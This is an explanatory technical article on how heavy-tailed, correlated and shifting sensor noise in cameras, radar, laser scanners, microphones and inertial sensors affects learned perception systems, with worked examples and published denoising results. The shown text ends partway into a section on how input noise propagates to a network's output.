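# Robustness of learned perception to heavy-tailed, coloured and shifted sensor noise

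## What sensor noise is and how it departs from the Gaussian assumption

A learned perception system is a model trained on data to turn sensor readings into an estimate, a label, a detection or a transcript. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers, radar detectors and learned filters that track moving objects. Sensor noise is the part of a reading that does not come from what the sensor is meant to measure. A system is robust to noise to the extent that its output stays correct when the noise grows or changes. Engineers usually train and test these systems with noise that is Gaussian, independent from sample to sample, and the same in training as in use. Real sensors often break all three assumptions, because extreme values occur more often than a Gaussian predicts, the noise in neighbouring samples is correlated, and the noise statistics change after deployment.

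The usual starting point is the measurement equation

$$y = s + n,$$

where $y$ is the reading, $s$ the signal and $n$ the noise. For an image each of these is an array with one number per pixel; for sound, a sequence with one number per instant. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025), a study of robots that learn models of their own bodies from camera images, uses the equation in its most common form: it adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to each pixel and clips the result to the range 0 to 255.

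In the equation $y = s + n$, the distribution of the noise $n$ can depend on the signal $s$. Light arrives as photons, and the number that reach a pixel in a fixed time follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026, *VERaiPHY*). If a pixel receives 10,000 photons on average, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the signal. If it receives 100 on average, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the signal. The noise therefore changes when a camera moves into a darker room, even though the camera itself has not changed.

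The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal power divided by the noise power, where power means the average of the squared values. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The bright pixel above has an SNR of 10,000, or 40 decibels, and the dim one has an SNR of 100, or 20 decibels. Because the SNR compares only average power, two noises with the same SNR can still differ in most other respects.

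### Why Gaussian noise is the default

The best-known reason for assuming Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, by which the normalised sum of many independent random quantities, each with finite variance, approaches a Gaussian distribution. Much electronic noise is such a sum because it comes from the thermal motion of huge numbers of electrons. The Gaussian is also convenient. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) point out in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* that its mean and variance define it completely, and that it has the maximum entropy of all distributions with those two values, so choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them.

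Then there is the training loss. Suppose that the correct output $z$ equals the model's prediction $f(y)$ plus a Gaussian error of fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The negative logarithm of the probability of $z$ is then

$$\frac{(z - f(y))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

so choosing the model that makes the training data most probable is the same as minimising the mean squared error. Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal (2026), in *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss*, describe this link and add that practice frequently violates the Gaussian assumption behind it. It is also a weaker reason than it looks. The quantity that squared error treats as Gaussian is the residual, the difference between the observed value and the model's prediction of it, and this sits at the output of the network. A nonlinear network can turn Gaussian noise at the sensor into lopsided errors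 at the output, so the popularity of squared error is no evidence about the sensor.

The central limit theorem does not always justify assuming Gaussian noise. It concerns sums of many contributions, but a lightning strike or a bit corrupted in transmission is one large event. With a finite number of contributions, the Gaussian approximation is good near the centre of the distribution but poor in the tails, where rare, large errors occur. The theorem also does not establish whether successive samples are correlated or whether the noise will change over time. Kundu and colleagues list sensor imperfections, transmission disturbances and impulsive interference among the causes of non-Gaussian noise in sensing systems, and Yuan and colleagues cite reports of impulsive noise in photographs, radar, sonar, electrocardiograms and magnetic resonance images.

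### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values far more often than Gaussian noise of the same typical size. Camera read noise, the error that a camera's electronics add as they read out each pixel, can be heavy-tailed. When the extremes appear as isolated large spikes, the noise is called impulsive. Most models of heavy-tailed noise use one of two families of distributions.

The Student-t distribution has the density

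$$p(x) \propto \left[1 + \frac{1}{\nu}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

with centre $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and degrees of freedom $\nu$. For large $\nu$ it approaches a Gaussian, and for $\nu = 1$ it is the Cauchy distribution. Far from the centre the density falls only as the power $|x|^{-(\nu+1)}$, whereas a Gaussian falls exponentially in the square of the distance. The variance is $\nu\sigma^2/(\nu-2)$ when $\nu$ exceeds 2; at 2 and below there is no finite variance. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025), a paper on filters for tracking, uses an equivalent recipe which suggests one way such noise could arise: draw a variance at random from an inverse-gamma distribution, then draw a Gaussian value with that variance. A sensor whose noise is Gaussian at every moment, but whose noise level fluctuates, can thus have heavy tails over a long recording.

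A small calculation shows how much the tails matter. Take a Gaussian with variance 1 and a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, and give the latter a scale of $1/\sqrt{3}$ so that its variance is also 1. The chance that the Student-t value lies more than $x$ from zero is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan x + \frac{x}{1+x^2}\right).$$

For $x = 5$ this probability is about 0.32%, compared with about 5.7 in 10 million for a Gaussian. The expected counts in a frame of one million pixels are:

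| Standard deviations from the mean | Gaussian: pixels beyond | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom: pixels beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,000 | 182,000 |
| 2 | 45,500 | 40,500 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 13,800 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3,200 |
| 10 | effectively none | 420 |

The two frames have the same SNR. Most pixels in the Student-t frame are cleaner than in the Gaussian one, since fewer have errors larger than one standard deviation. The variance is concentrated in a few thousand pixels with very large errors. Which frame is harder for a given network depends on whether many small errors or a few huge ones degrade its output more.

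Instead of matching the variance, a fair comparison could match the median absolute deviation, the value that half of the noise magnitudes fall below. This requires scaling up the Student-t noise, which raises the count beyond 5 Gaussian standard deviations from about 3,200 to about 10,900. An experiment that compares types of noise "at the same level" has to choose which measure to match.

The second family, the alpha-stable distributions, has no simple density formula except in special cases. Its symmetric members have instead a simple characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of the density:

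$$\phi(t) = \exp\left(i\delta t - \gamma|t|^{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the centre, $\gamma$ (the dispersion) sets the level, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 2, sets the weight of the tails, with smaller values giving heavier tails. An $\alpha$ of 2 gives a Gaussian and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. The variance is infinite for every $\alpha$ below 2, and the mean is undefined when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. The distributions are called stable because the sum of two independent values with the same $\alpha$ is also alpha-stable with that $\alpha$.

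The generalised central limit theorem is the theoretical justification for the alpha-stable family. If suitably normalised sums of independent, identically distributed quantities converge to any distribution other than a single fixed value, that distribution is alpha-stable. Yuan and colleagues justify their noise model with this theorem, which they state too broadly, as if every such sum converged, and with earlier fits to telephone switching noise, laser gyroscopes and power-line communication. The fits are the better argument, because a sum of contributions with finite variance still tends to a Gaussian, even if the contributions follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Physical contributions have finite energy, so an $\alpha$ of 1.5 fitted to real data describes the noise over some range of sizes but cannot hold for arbitrarily large values.

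For a sensor that saturates and can record only finite numbers, infinite variance mainly means that the measured variance is not a stable property of the noise. It jumps whenever a new largest value arrives, and it depends on the length of the recording and where the sensor clips. Averaging also reduces such noise less than it reduces Gaussian noise. Averaging $N$ independent alpha-stable readings reduces the spread by a factor of $N^{1-1/\alpha}$ (for $\alpha$ of 1 or more), so a thousand readings reduce Gaussian noise about 32-fold, noise with $\alpha = 1.5$ tenfold, and Cauchy noise not at all.

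The ordinary SNR also fails under this model, because its denominator, the noise variance, is infinite. *Blind decoding in α-Stable noise* (2019), on error-correcting codes, and *Communication System Design and Analysis for Asynchronous Molecular Timing Channels* (2018) both use a geometric SNR instead. It replaces the variance with a quantity built from the average *logarithm* of the noise magnitude, which is finite for the whole family. *Information Measures, Inequalities and Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation* (2016) proposes a different measure of power for the same purpose. A decibel figure for alpha-stable noise may therefore not be comparable with one for Gaussian noise.

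Clipping pixel values to a fixed range cuts off the tails of the noise. A clipped image with "Cauchy noise" therefore contains a truncated version of that noise, and many of its pixels may be pure black or pure white. Yuan and colleagues scaled their images to the range 0 to 1 and clipped them to that range again after adding noise. They judged the results unreliable for $\alpha$ below 0.5, where about a third of the pixel values hit the limits.

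### Colour

Heavy tails concern the values that single samples take. Colour concerns how samples relate to each other. For zero-mean noise whose statistics do not change along the recording, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the average product of two samples that lie $k$ steps apart:

$$R(k) = \mathbb{E}[n_t\, n_{t+k}].$$

At lag zero this is the variance. The power spectral density (PSD) contains the same information arranged by frequency, and is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation:

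$$S(f) = \sum_{k} R(k)\, e^{-2\pi i f k}.$$

The area under the power spectral density (PSD) is the total noise power. White noise has no autocorrelation at any nonzero lag, so its PSD is flat. Coloured noise has a PSD that varies with frequency, so nearby samples are correlated. The PSD of pink noise falls as one over frequency, so much of its power is in slow drifts.

Correlation between noise samples changes how much averaging reduces noise. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The average of many such samples has about 19 times the variance it would have with white noise of the same power, so averaging a thousand of them reduces noise only as much as averaging about 53 independent samples. The difference between two neighbours, however, has a tenth of its white-noise variance, because most of the noise cancels.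 Whether coloured noise does more damage than white noise therefore depends on which frequencies the system relies on.

A histogram of the noise cannot reveal any of this, because shuffling the samples of a coloured recording destroys the correlation but leaves the histogram unchanged. Noise can also be both heavy-tailed and coloured. *Distributionally Robust Frequency Response Estimation Using Non-Steady-State Frequency-Domain Data* (2026), on identifying how a system responds at each frequency, simulates noise with a larger amplitude at high frequencies and draws it from Gaussian, Student-t and Cauchy distributions in turn. The heaviest-tailed of these have no finite variance and therefore no ordinary PSD, so the study sets the noise size at each frequency by the median absolute deviation.

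A flat PSD does not prove that noise samples are independent. Grosso and colleagues give the general rule that independent quantities have zero covariance (where it exists), but quantities with zero covariance can still be dependent. Jointly Gaussian noise is an exception, since zero covariance then does imply independence, so engineers who work with Gaussian models can ignore the distinction. It matters again when the noise is heavy-tailed. If the noise level fluctuates slowly, as in the random-variance recipe above, spikes arrive in bursts even though the sign of each one is random and the autocorrelation is zero.

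### Noise shift

Noise shift is a difference between the noise distribution in training and the one in use. The simplest case is a change of level, which scales the noise by a constant, as when a camera raises its amplifier gain. A change of shape alters the tails and can leave the variance unchanged, which is how the Gaussian and Student-t frames in the table differ. A change of correlation alters the PSD and can leave the histogram unchanged, for example when a new processing step spreads each error over neighbouring pixels and the noise is then rescaled to its original level.

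A monitor that tracks only the variance of the noise will detect a change in its level but can miss a change in the shape of its distribution or in its correlation. A robustness test that adds white Gaussian noise at five increasing strengths has a similar limitation, because it varies only the level.

In the field, the changes tend to occur together. Legged robots that walk using depth cameras often learn in simulation, and *REDACT* (2026) describes how engineers handle the gap between simulated and measured depth. They either add synthetic degradations during training or downsample and blur the depth images to remove fine differences. The first method covers only the degradations that someone anticipated. The paper also points out that noise, occlusion and unfamiliar terrain can corrupt regions of very different sizes, which makes it hard to bound the corrupted area in advance. Because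 occlusion and terrain change the signal as well as the noise, a drop in performance between simulator and robot does not measure noise shift alone.

### Noise in the input and noise in the targets

Training data can also have noise in the targets, the answers that the model learns to reproduce. If $s$ is a clean signal and $z$ its correct answer, input noise turns the training pair $(s, z)$ into $(s + n, z)$, and target noise turns it into $(s, z + \varepsilon)$. For a classifier, target noise means wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines the additive form for regression and a form in which the target error depends on the input.

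The simplest possible model shows why the difference matters. Let the correct answer be $z = us$ and fit a straight line through the origin by squared error. Zero-mean target noise that is independent of the signal leaves the best slope at $u$; it makes the estimate less certain, and more data cures that. Input noise pulls the best slope down to

$$u\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of signal and noise. If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, the fitted slope is $0.8u$ however much data there is. That slope is the right one for inputs with that much noise, and it gives answers that are 20% too small on clean ones. Input noise during training thus ties the model to a noise level, and a later change of level makes the fit wrong. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021), which analyses the random fluctuations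 of gradient-based training, finds that the two kinds of noise produce fluctuations of similar form. The resemblance lies in how training jitters. It does not extend to where training ends up.

Noise in training targets and noise in inputs need different remedies. A robust loss grows more slowly than the square of the residual when residuals are large, which limits the influence of outlying targets. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) gets this effect by training a network to output a Student-t distribution instead of a single estimate, so that cycles with large residuals contribute less to the gradient. But the loss is computed only during training, when targets are available, so it can help a deployed network handle a spike in its input only through its earlier effect on the weights. Noise augmentation, which adds artificial noise to training inputs while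 keeping their labels the same, prepares the network for such spikes but does not address labels that were already wrong.

Research has mostly studied label noise and input noise separately. *Robust Learning under Hybrid Noise* (2024) reviews label noise and feature noise (its name for input noise) as separate literatures, and criticises one label-noise method for ignoring feature noise. In phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase, *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly allows corrupted responses but assumes that the inputs are known exactly. A guarantee proved under that assumption does not apply when the inputs come from a noisy sensor.

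The distinction between input noise and target noise can blur in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce a signal at their output. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) trains a network on the normal pattern of radar echoes from the sea surface, using the noisy echo as both input and target. A few spikes can then dominate a Gaussian loss, and a Student-t likelihood directly addresses this. Kundu and colleagues also use a robust loss, but their network receives corrupted images and they compute the residual against the clean original. Because the target is clean, a large residual means that the network failed on a hard input, and a loss that discounts the residual gives less weight to a correct target.

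## How cameras, microphones, radar and laser scanners produce such noise

A digital camera produces heavy-tailed noise, correlated noise and noise shift at once, each from a known stage of its electronics. In radar, laser scanners and microphones, most of these problems come from the surroundings, such as sea waves, snowflakes and other people talking. Inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, drift because the devices slowly change.

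### From photons to digital numbers

Light that reaches a pixel frees electrons in the silicon. The pixel's circuit turns the collected charge into a voltage, and a converter rounds the voltage to a whole number. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, built a noise model that follows these stages. It applies to raw images, the numbers that the sensor records before the camera adjusts colour and contrast:

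$$D = K(I + N_p) + N_{read} + N_{row} + N_q.$$

Here $D$ is the recorded value, $I$ is the expected number of electrons, and $K$ is the gain in digital units per electron. The four noise terms behave very differently.

Photon shot noise, $N_p$, is the signal-dependent Poisson fluctuation in the number of electrons. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance describes it well in bright light but poorly in the dark. For example, a Poisson count with a mean of 2 is zero about 14% of the time and never negative, whereas the matching Gaussian falls below zero about 8% of the time. Engineers can apply a transform, such as a square root, that makes the variance nearly constant, and then use a denoiser designed for Gaussian noise. But the transformed noise often keeps heavier tails than a true Gaussian, as *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) points out,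 which degrades low-light restoration.

Read noise, $N_{read}$, combines thermal noise in the circuit, dark current (electrons freed by heat instead of light) and noise from the source follower, the transistor that buffers each pixel's voltage. Defects in the silicon randomly capture and release charge carriers, which can make the transistor's output jump between levels. Wei and colleagues attribute the heavy tails of read noise to these jumps and to slow flicker in the same transistor, or to spikes from dark current.

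Row noise, $N_{row}$, arises because the sensor reads out its pixels one row at a time, so a disturbance during readout shifts the whole row. The model draws one Gaussian value per row and adds it to every pixel in that row. Because this noise is correlated within a row, its effect is larger than its variance suggests. If the row offsets have a tenth of the standard deviation of the read noise, two pixels in the same row have a correlation of only about 1%. But averaging over a row of 4,000 pixels shrinks the read noise 63-fold and does not reduce the row offset, which is then about six times as large as the remaining read noise. The eye averages in much the same way, which is why faint banding is so visible in dark photographs.

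Quantisation noise, $N_q$, is the converter's rounding error. In the model, this error is uniform between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, where $q$ is the step size, and has variance $q^2/12$. It has no tails and matters only when the signal spans just a few steps.

### Calibrating the model to a camera

Wei and colleagues estimate the parameters from two kinds of photograph. Flat-field frames show a uniformly lit surface. For bias frames, the photographer caps the lens in a dark room and uses the shortest exposure.

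The flat-field frames give the gain. Because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = K\,(KI) + V_0,$$

where $KI$ is the noise-free signal in digital units and $V_0$ the variance of everything that does not depend on light. A plot of variance against signal is therefore a straight line with slope $K$. If patches with signals of 100 and 300 units have variances of 250 and 650, for instance, the gain is 2 and $V_0$ is 50. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, the extended version of the work, show measured points from three cameras lying almost exactly on such lines.

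Wei and colleagues estimated the rest from the bias frames. They used the mean of each row as an estimate of that row's offset, since the other noise largely averages out along the row. These offsets showed no significant departure from a Gaussian in a Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for Gaussian shape. This is compatible with the Gaussian choice but does not prove it. They then subtracted the row offsets and fitted a distribution to the remaining noise, whose histogram looked Gaussian in the middle but not at the extremes.

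They chose the Tukey lambda family, which has no simple density but a very simple quantile function. The value that a fraction $p$ of the noise falls below is, before scaling,

$$Q_\lambda(p) = \frac{p^\lambda - (1-p)^\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.14$ the distribution is close to a Gaussian, and smaller values of $\lambda$ give heavier tails. At $\lambda = -1$ the tails fall off like those of a Cauchy distribution. For any positive $\lambda$, the magnitude of the noise cannot exceed $1/\lambda$ times the scale. A fit slightly below 0.14 therefore indicates more large values than a Gaussian would give within the recorded range, but it does not imply infinite variance.

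They found $\lambda$ with a probability-plot correlation coefficient. For each $\lambda$ in a range, this method sorts the $n$ noise values, pairs the $i$-th smallest with $Q_\lambda$ at a fraction of about $(i-\tfrac12)/n$, and computes the correlation of the pairs. If the family member has the right shape, the pairs lie on a straight line. The $\lambda$ with the highest correlation sets the shape, and the slope of its line gives the scale. In one example the squared correlation, $R^2$, was 0.972 for the fitted Tukey lambda and 0.886 for a Gaussian.

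The best $\lambda$ differed between cameras, so no single heavy-tailed distribution describes the noise of all of them. The gain and the noise scales also change with the ISO setting, which controls amplification. Wei and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each noise scale against the logarithm of the gain, and sampled the gain and noise scales together from around those lines. They found no clear relation between $\lambda$ and the gain, so they sampled $\lambda$ from the values they had measured.

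A probability plot pools all the pixels, so it cannot show where each value came from. If every pixel has Gaussian noise but some pixels are noisier than others, the pooled histogram has heavy tails, by the same random-variance mechanism that produces a Student-t distribution. A simulator that places spikes at new random positions in each frame would match that histogram, but in the real camera the large errors would recur at the same pixels.

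### What the model did for denoising

Wei and colleagues designed the model to make training data. They divided clean raw photographs by a factor between 100 and 300 to imitate darkness, added simulated noise and multiplied the result by the same factor. They trained the same U-Net architecture separately on several versions of this noise and on real pairs of short, noisy and long, clean exposures of the same scene. They then tested all the networks on denoising real dark photographs from a Sony camera in the See-in-the-Dark dataset.

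The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the square of the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error, in decibels. A gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. These are the 2021 results, where the column headings give the factor by which the short exposure received less light:

| Training noise | ×100 | ×250 | ×300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, with variance that grows with the signal | 40.44 | 35.67 | 32.26 |
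| Poisson shot noise and Gaussian read noise | 41.26 | 37.27 | 33.68 |
| The same with Tukey lambda read noise | 41.64 | 38.20 | 34.56 |
| The same plus colour offsets | 42.55 | 40.44 | 36.29 |
| The same plus row noise | 42.62 | 40.55 | 36.33 |
| The same plus quantisation | 42.75 | 40.60 | 36.46 |
| Real pairs | 42.76 | 40.59 | 36.48 |

The complete model matched real pairs, and at ×250 its squared error was about a third of that of the common Gaussian approximation. Modelling the heavy tail added 0.4 to 0.9 decibels. The same change added 0.8 to 2.3 decibels in the 2020 paper, which tested only indoor scenes, so the benefit depends a good deal on the test set.

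The largest single step in the table came from the mean of the read noise rather than its tails. The 2020 model set this mean to zero, but bias frames showed that each colour channel had a small offset from the black level, the value the camera records for no light. An offset of 2 units becomes 400 after 200-fold brightening, and because the offsets differ between channels, the picture turns purple. Such an offset is the extreme case of correlated noise. It shifts every pixel in a channel together, so averaging within the frame cannot remove it.

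Wei and colleagues also photographed ten indoor scenes with four cameras, to test what happens when the camera changes. The real-pair network had seen only Sony images. At ×100 the 2021 scores were:

| Camera | Real Sony pairs | Signal-dependent Gaussian | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony A7S2 | 44.50 | 42.46 | 45.44 |
| Nikon D850 | 41.28 | 40.29 | 42.27 |
| Canon 70D | 40.10 | 40.94 | 41.20 |
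| Canon 700D | 39.05 | 40.08 | 40.49 |

On both Canon cameras, real data from the wrong camera gave worse results than crude simulated noise. This is noise shift caused by an ordinary change of camera. But the full model beat the Gaussian one only narrowly on the Canons, and the 2020 version, without colour offsets, had a lower PSNR than the Gaussian model in three of the four Canon comparisons.

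An exact fit may not be necessary either. For a Fuji camera they had not calibrated, Wei and colleagues trained a network on noise simulated with parameters from the other cameras. It scored 38.33 decibels at ×250, against 38.56 for a network trained on real Fuji pairs and 34.86 for one trained on signal-dependent Gaussian noise. So although the tails differ between cameras, training on a range of plausible tails worked nearly as well as training on real data.

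The benefit roughly carried over to perception. In dark photographs, off-the-shelf object recognition found an average of 1.55 objects per image without denoising, 3.17 after denoising by the network trained on signal-dependent Gaussian noise, and 3.43 after denoising by the one trained with the full model. It found 4.23 in long exposures of the same scenes. False detections also raise this count, so it is weaker evidence than the PSNR figures.

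### Camera noise models in 2025 and 2026

Later models outscore Wei and colleagues' model, mostly because they represent structure that stays fixed across the frame. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, calibrated every pixel separately. For each pixel, the average over many bias frames gives the fixed-pattern noise, an error that repeats in every photograph, and the variance gives the random noise level. The variances of 100 randomly chosen pixels differed by about 3 units, and a separate fit usually described a pixel better than one fit for the whole sensor. This supports the suspicion that differences between pixels account for part of the heavy tail in pooled read noise.

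Zeng also multiplies dark-current noise by a factor specific to each pixel, instead of adding the two effects. With the same type of U-Net, this noise model scored 41.81 decibels at ×100, compared with 40.36 for Wei and colleagues' model. In Zeng's ablation, modelling dark current accounted for 0.7 of those decibels and per-pixel calibration for about 0.3. The test used one Sony camera, 160 images and other groups' ready-made networks, which were not calibrated to that individual camera. In theory, the number of thermal electrons should grow in proportion to exposure time, but Zeng used a square-root curve because it worked better.

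Other methods avoid choosing a distribution. Some add real dark frames to clean images, which preserves the tails and patterns of the camera's noise. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) trains a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to produce camera noise. The model reproduced a low-frequency glow at the bottom of real frames that left purplish artefacts when other methods denoised the image.

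*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches. On the See-in-the-Dark photographs at ×250, the diffusion approach scored 41.28 decibels, a method that needs only two calibration shots per ISO setting scored 41.24, and the 2021 model of Wei and colleagues scored 40.60. Five years of work have added less than 0.7 decibels on this test, whereas the 2021 model had improved on the signal-dependent Gaussian noise model by nearly 5 decibels.

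Their own method, by contrast, assumes nothing about the camera. A small network estimates the black-level error of each colour channel and subtracts it, and a general denoiser removes the remaining noise. They trained on Gaussian read noise, which has no heavy tail, but over parameter ranges more than twice as wide as those measured on four cameras. On the Nikon at ×200 the method reached 42.82 decibels, against 40.36 for the calibrated model of Wei and colleagues. Adding the black-level estimator to a denoiser trained without black-level errors raised its score from 40.81 to 42.75, so nearly all the gain came from correcting those errors. On that camera, an error in the mean of the noise did far more harm than an error in its tail. The calibrated methods still scored higher on the See-in-the-Dark set, where fixed patterns are strong.

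Adding random offsets to the training noise was not an adequate substitute. It lowered the Nikon score at ×100 from 43.55 to 41.70, apparently because the network tried to correct colour patch by patch. The estimator needs the whole frame, and the score at ×200 dropped from 42.82 to 37.54 when it processed the image in small tiles.

Mohammadi and colleagues also traced a colour error in the reference images of SIDD, a widely used smartphone dataset, to how its makers processed them. They subtracted the black level and clipped negative values to zero before averaging a burst of frames. If a black pixel has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, clipping raises its average from zero to about $0.4\sigma$. White balance then amplifies this offset unequally across the colour channels, which turns dark areas purple. Networks trained with these images as targets learned to produce the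 tint.

Phone sensors have small, closely spaced pixels, and light or charge can leak between them. Zhou (2026), in *LiteKD-Net*, adds this crosstalk to the model of Wei and colleagues by slightly blurring the noisy image before quantisation. Each pixel keeps a fraction $1-5c$ of its value and receives small shares from its eight neighbours. For $c = 0.02$, noise that was independent before the blur has a correlation of about 4.5% between adjacent pixels. The physical argument is sound, but Zhou did not test the denoiser with and without crosstalk, so the practical value of modelling it is unknown.

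### Radar clutter

Radar clutter is the unwanted echo from the sea, the ground or rain. The echo from one patch of surface is the sum of many small reflections, and it would be Gaussian if the patch contained very many reflectors of steady strength. On the sea, long waves tilt and bunch the small ripples that reflect the beam, and breaking crests add strong echoes, so the average power varies from patch to patch. A radar with finer range resolution receives spikier clutter because each patch is smaller and contains fewer waves. On land, a building or a bare rock among weak reflectors also makes the clutter spikier.

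Feintuch, Permuter and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter*, use the standard description, the K-distribution:

$$c = \sqrt{s}\,z.$$

The vector $z$ is complex Gaussian noise over successive pulses, and $s$ is a random power with a gamma distribution of mean 1 and variance $1/\nu$, so a small $\nu$ means spiky clutter. Student-t noise is constructed similarly, but with an inverse-gamma variance instead of a gamma one. The clutter model has lighter tails than Student-t noise, and all its moments are finite.

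These tails are still heavy enough to make a detection threshold set for Gaussian clutter unreliable. For $\nu = 0.5$, the probability that the clutter power exceeds $x$ times its mean is exactly $e^{-\sqrt{2x}}$, compared with $e^{-x}$ for Gaussian clutter. A false-alarm rate of one in a million under the Gaussian assumption requires a threshold of 13.8 times the mean power, but about one cell in 190 exceeds that threshold in the spiky clutter. Conventional detectors adapt the threshold to the energy in neighbouring cells, but a spike in one of those cells raises the threshold and can hide a real target.

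The clutter is correlated in time because the water's surface moves slowly. Feintuch and colleagues used recordings from a radar on the shore of Lake Ontario that sent one pulse every millisecond for 60 seconds, and water hardly moves in a millisecond. In sea clutter measured at wavelengths of about 3 centimetres, the fine fluctuations typically last around 10 milliseconds, so about ten successive pulses return nearly the same interference pattern. The underlying changes in power last for seconds. The clutter power is concentrated around the Doppler frequency that matches the surface's speed, where it masks targets moving at that speed. A later section covers training detectors on simulated clutter of this kind as a remedy.

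### Laser scanners in fog and snow

A laser scanner measures distance by timing the reflection of a light pulse. Fog droplets scatter part of the pulse straight back, which can create a false point close to the scanner, and they weaken the light on its way to the real object. Kuang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ResLPR*, a benchmark for recognising places from laser scans, simulate both effects. If the object at distance $R_0$ would return intensity $i$ in clear air, its return in fog is

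$$i_{hard} = i\,e^{-2\alpha R_0},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attenuation per metre and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. The simulator also computes the strongest return from the fog itself. If that exceeds $i_{hard}$, it moves the point towards the scanner.

Fog quickly weakens the real return. Meteorologists define the optical range as the distance over which 5% of a light beam survives. In fog with an optical range of 50 metres, an object 50 metres away returns 0.25% of its clear-air intensity, and an object at 100 metres returns about six parts in a million. The scanner therefore loses distant points, while the fog adds false ones near the sensor.

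The equation $y = s + n$ describes false readings from fog poorly, because they replace the true distance. The error is nearly always towards the scanner and can be tens of metres. Averaging repeated scans does not help while the fog remains. Snowflakes and raindrops are larger and sparser than fog droplets, so they produce isolated false points that change from scan to scan and are closer to impulsive noise. Kuang and colleagues simulate these points by scattering particles at a density set by the rate of snowfall or rain. Fog, snow and rain are also examples of noise shift, since a network trained on clear days receives data affected by them only after deployment.

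### Background sound

In most rooms and streets, background sound is far louder than a microphone's own electronic noise. This background noise is coloured because ventilation, traffic and wind put most of their power at low frequencies, partly because turbulence is strongest in large, slow eddies and partly because air absorbs high-pitched sound more strongly over distance. In a well-measured example from underwater microphones, the noise of wind on the sea surface falls by about 5 or 6 decibels with each doubling of frequency above roughly 1 kilohertz, which is steeper than the 3-decibel fall of pink noise.

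Clicks give microphone noise its heavy tail. Dropped cups, keyboards and, in warm shallow water, snapping shrimp all produce short pulses far above the average level. Gravitational-wave detectors have a similar mix of short bursts and background noise with a sloping spectrum.

Voices are harder to classify. A single competing talker is loud during syllables and silent between them, so a long recording has heavy tails. Crowd noise is closer to Gaussian because many independent voices add together, though its spectrum still has the slope of speech. A speech recogniser may also transcribe a single competing talker because the noise is itself speech, a problem that neither the histogram nor the PSD captures.

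### Drift in inertial sensors

A gyroscope measures the rate of rotation and an accelerometer measures acceleration. A navigation system adds up these readings over time to get an angle or a position. White noise partly cancels in the sum, but a slowly wandering offset, or bias, accumulates. Temperature changes, mechanical stress and flicker noise in the electronics shift the bias.

Engineers separate white noise from coloured noise with the Allan variance. They cut a long recording from a stationary sensor into blocks of length $\tau$, average each block and take half the mean squared difference between successive averages. The square root of this variance falls as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ for white noise, stays level for flicker noise and rises as $\sqrt{\tau}$ when the bias follows a random walk. The level stretch gives the bias instability, and averaging beyond it no longer reduces the error.

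In an inexpensive gyroscope of the kind used in phones, white noise typically causes a heading error of about 0.3 degrees after one hour, growing with the square root of time, and bias instability is around 10 degrees per hour. If a bias of that size persists, the estimated heading drifts by 10 degrees in an hour, more than 30 times the white-noise error. Position errors from accelerometers grow faster because acceleration must be integrated twice to give position. An offset of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces an error of 18 metres after one minute.

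## How noise at the input becomes error at the output

Two noises with equal power can cause very different amounts of output error, because a network amplifies some noise patterns and cancels others. For small noise, one formula gives the size of the output error, but it fails for large spikes. It also doesn't show which patterns a trained network amplifies, so researchers have to find those by experiment.

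### Small noise

Let $f$ be the network, $s$ the clean signal and $n$ the noise. If $n$ is small enough, the network behaves almost linearly around $s$:

$$f(s+n) \approx f(s) + Jn.$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives at $s$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. Suppose that the noise has zero mean and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries are the average products of the noise at each pair of inputs. The output error then has covariance

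$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Jn)(Jn)^{\top}\right] = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}.$$

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show what this implies. Give the noise in each pixel a variance of 1, and let the two values have a correlation of 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$
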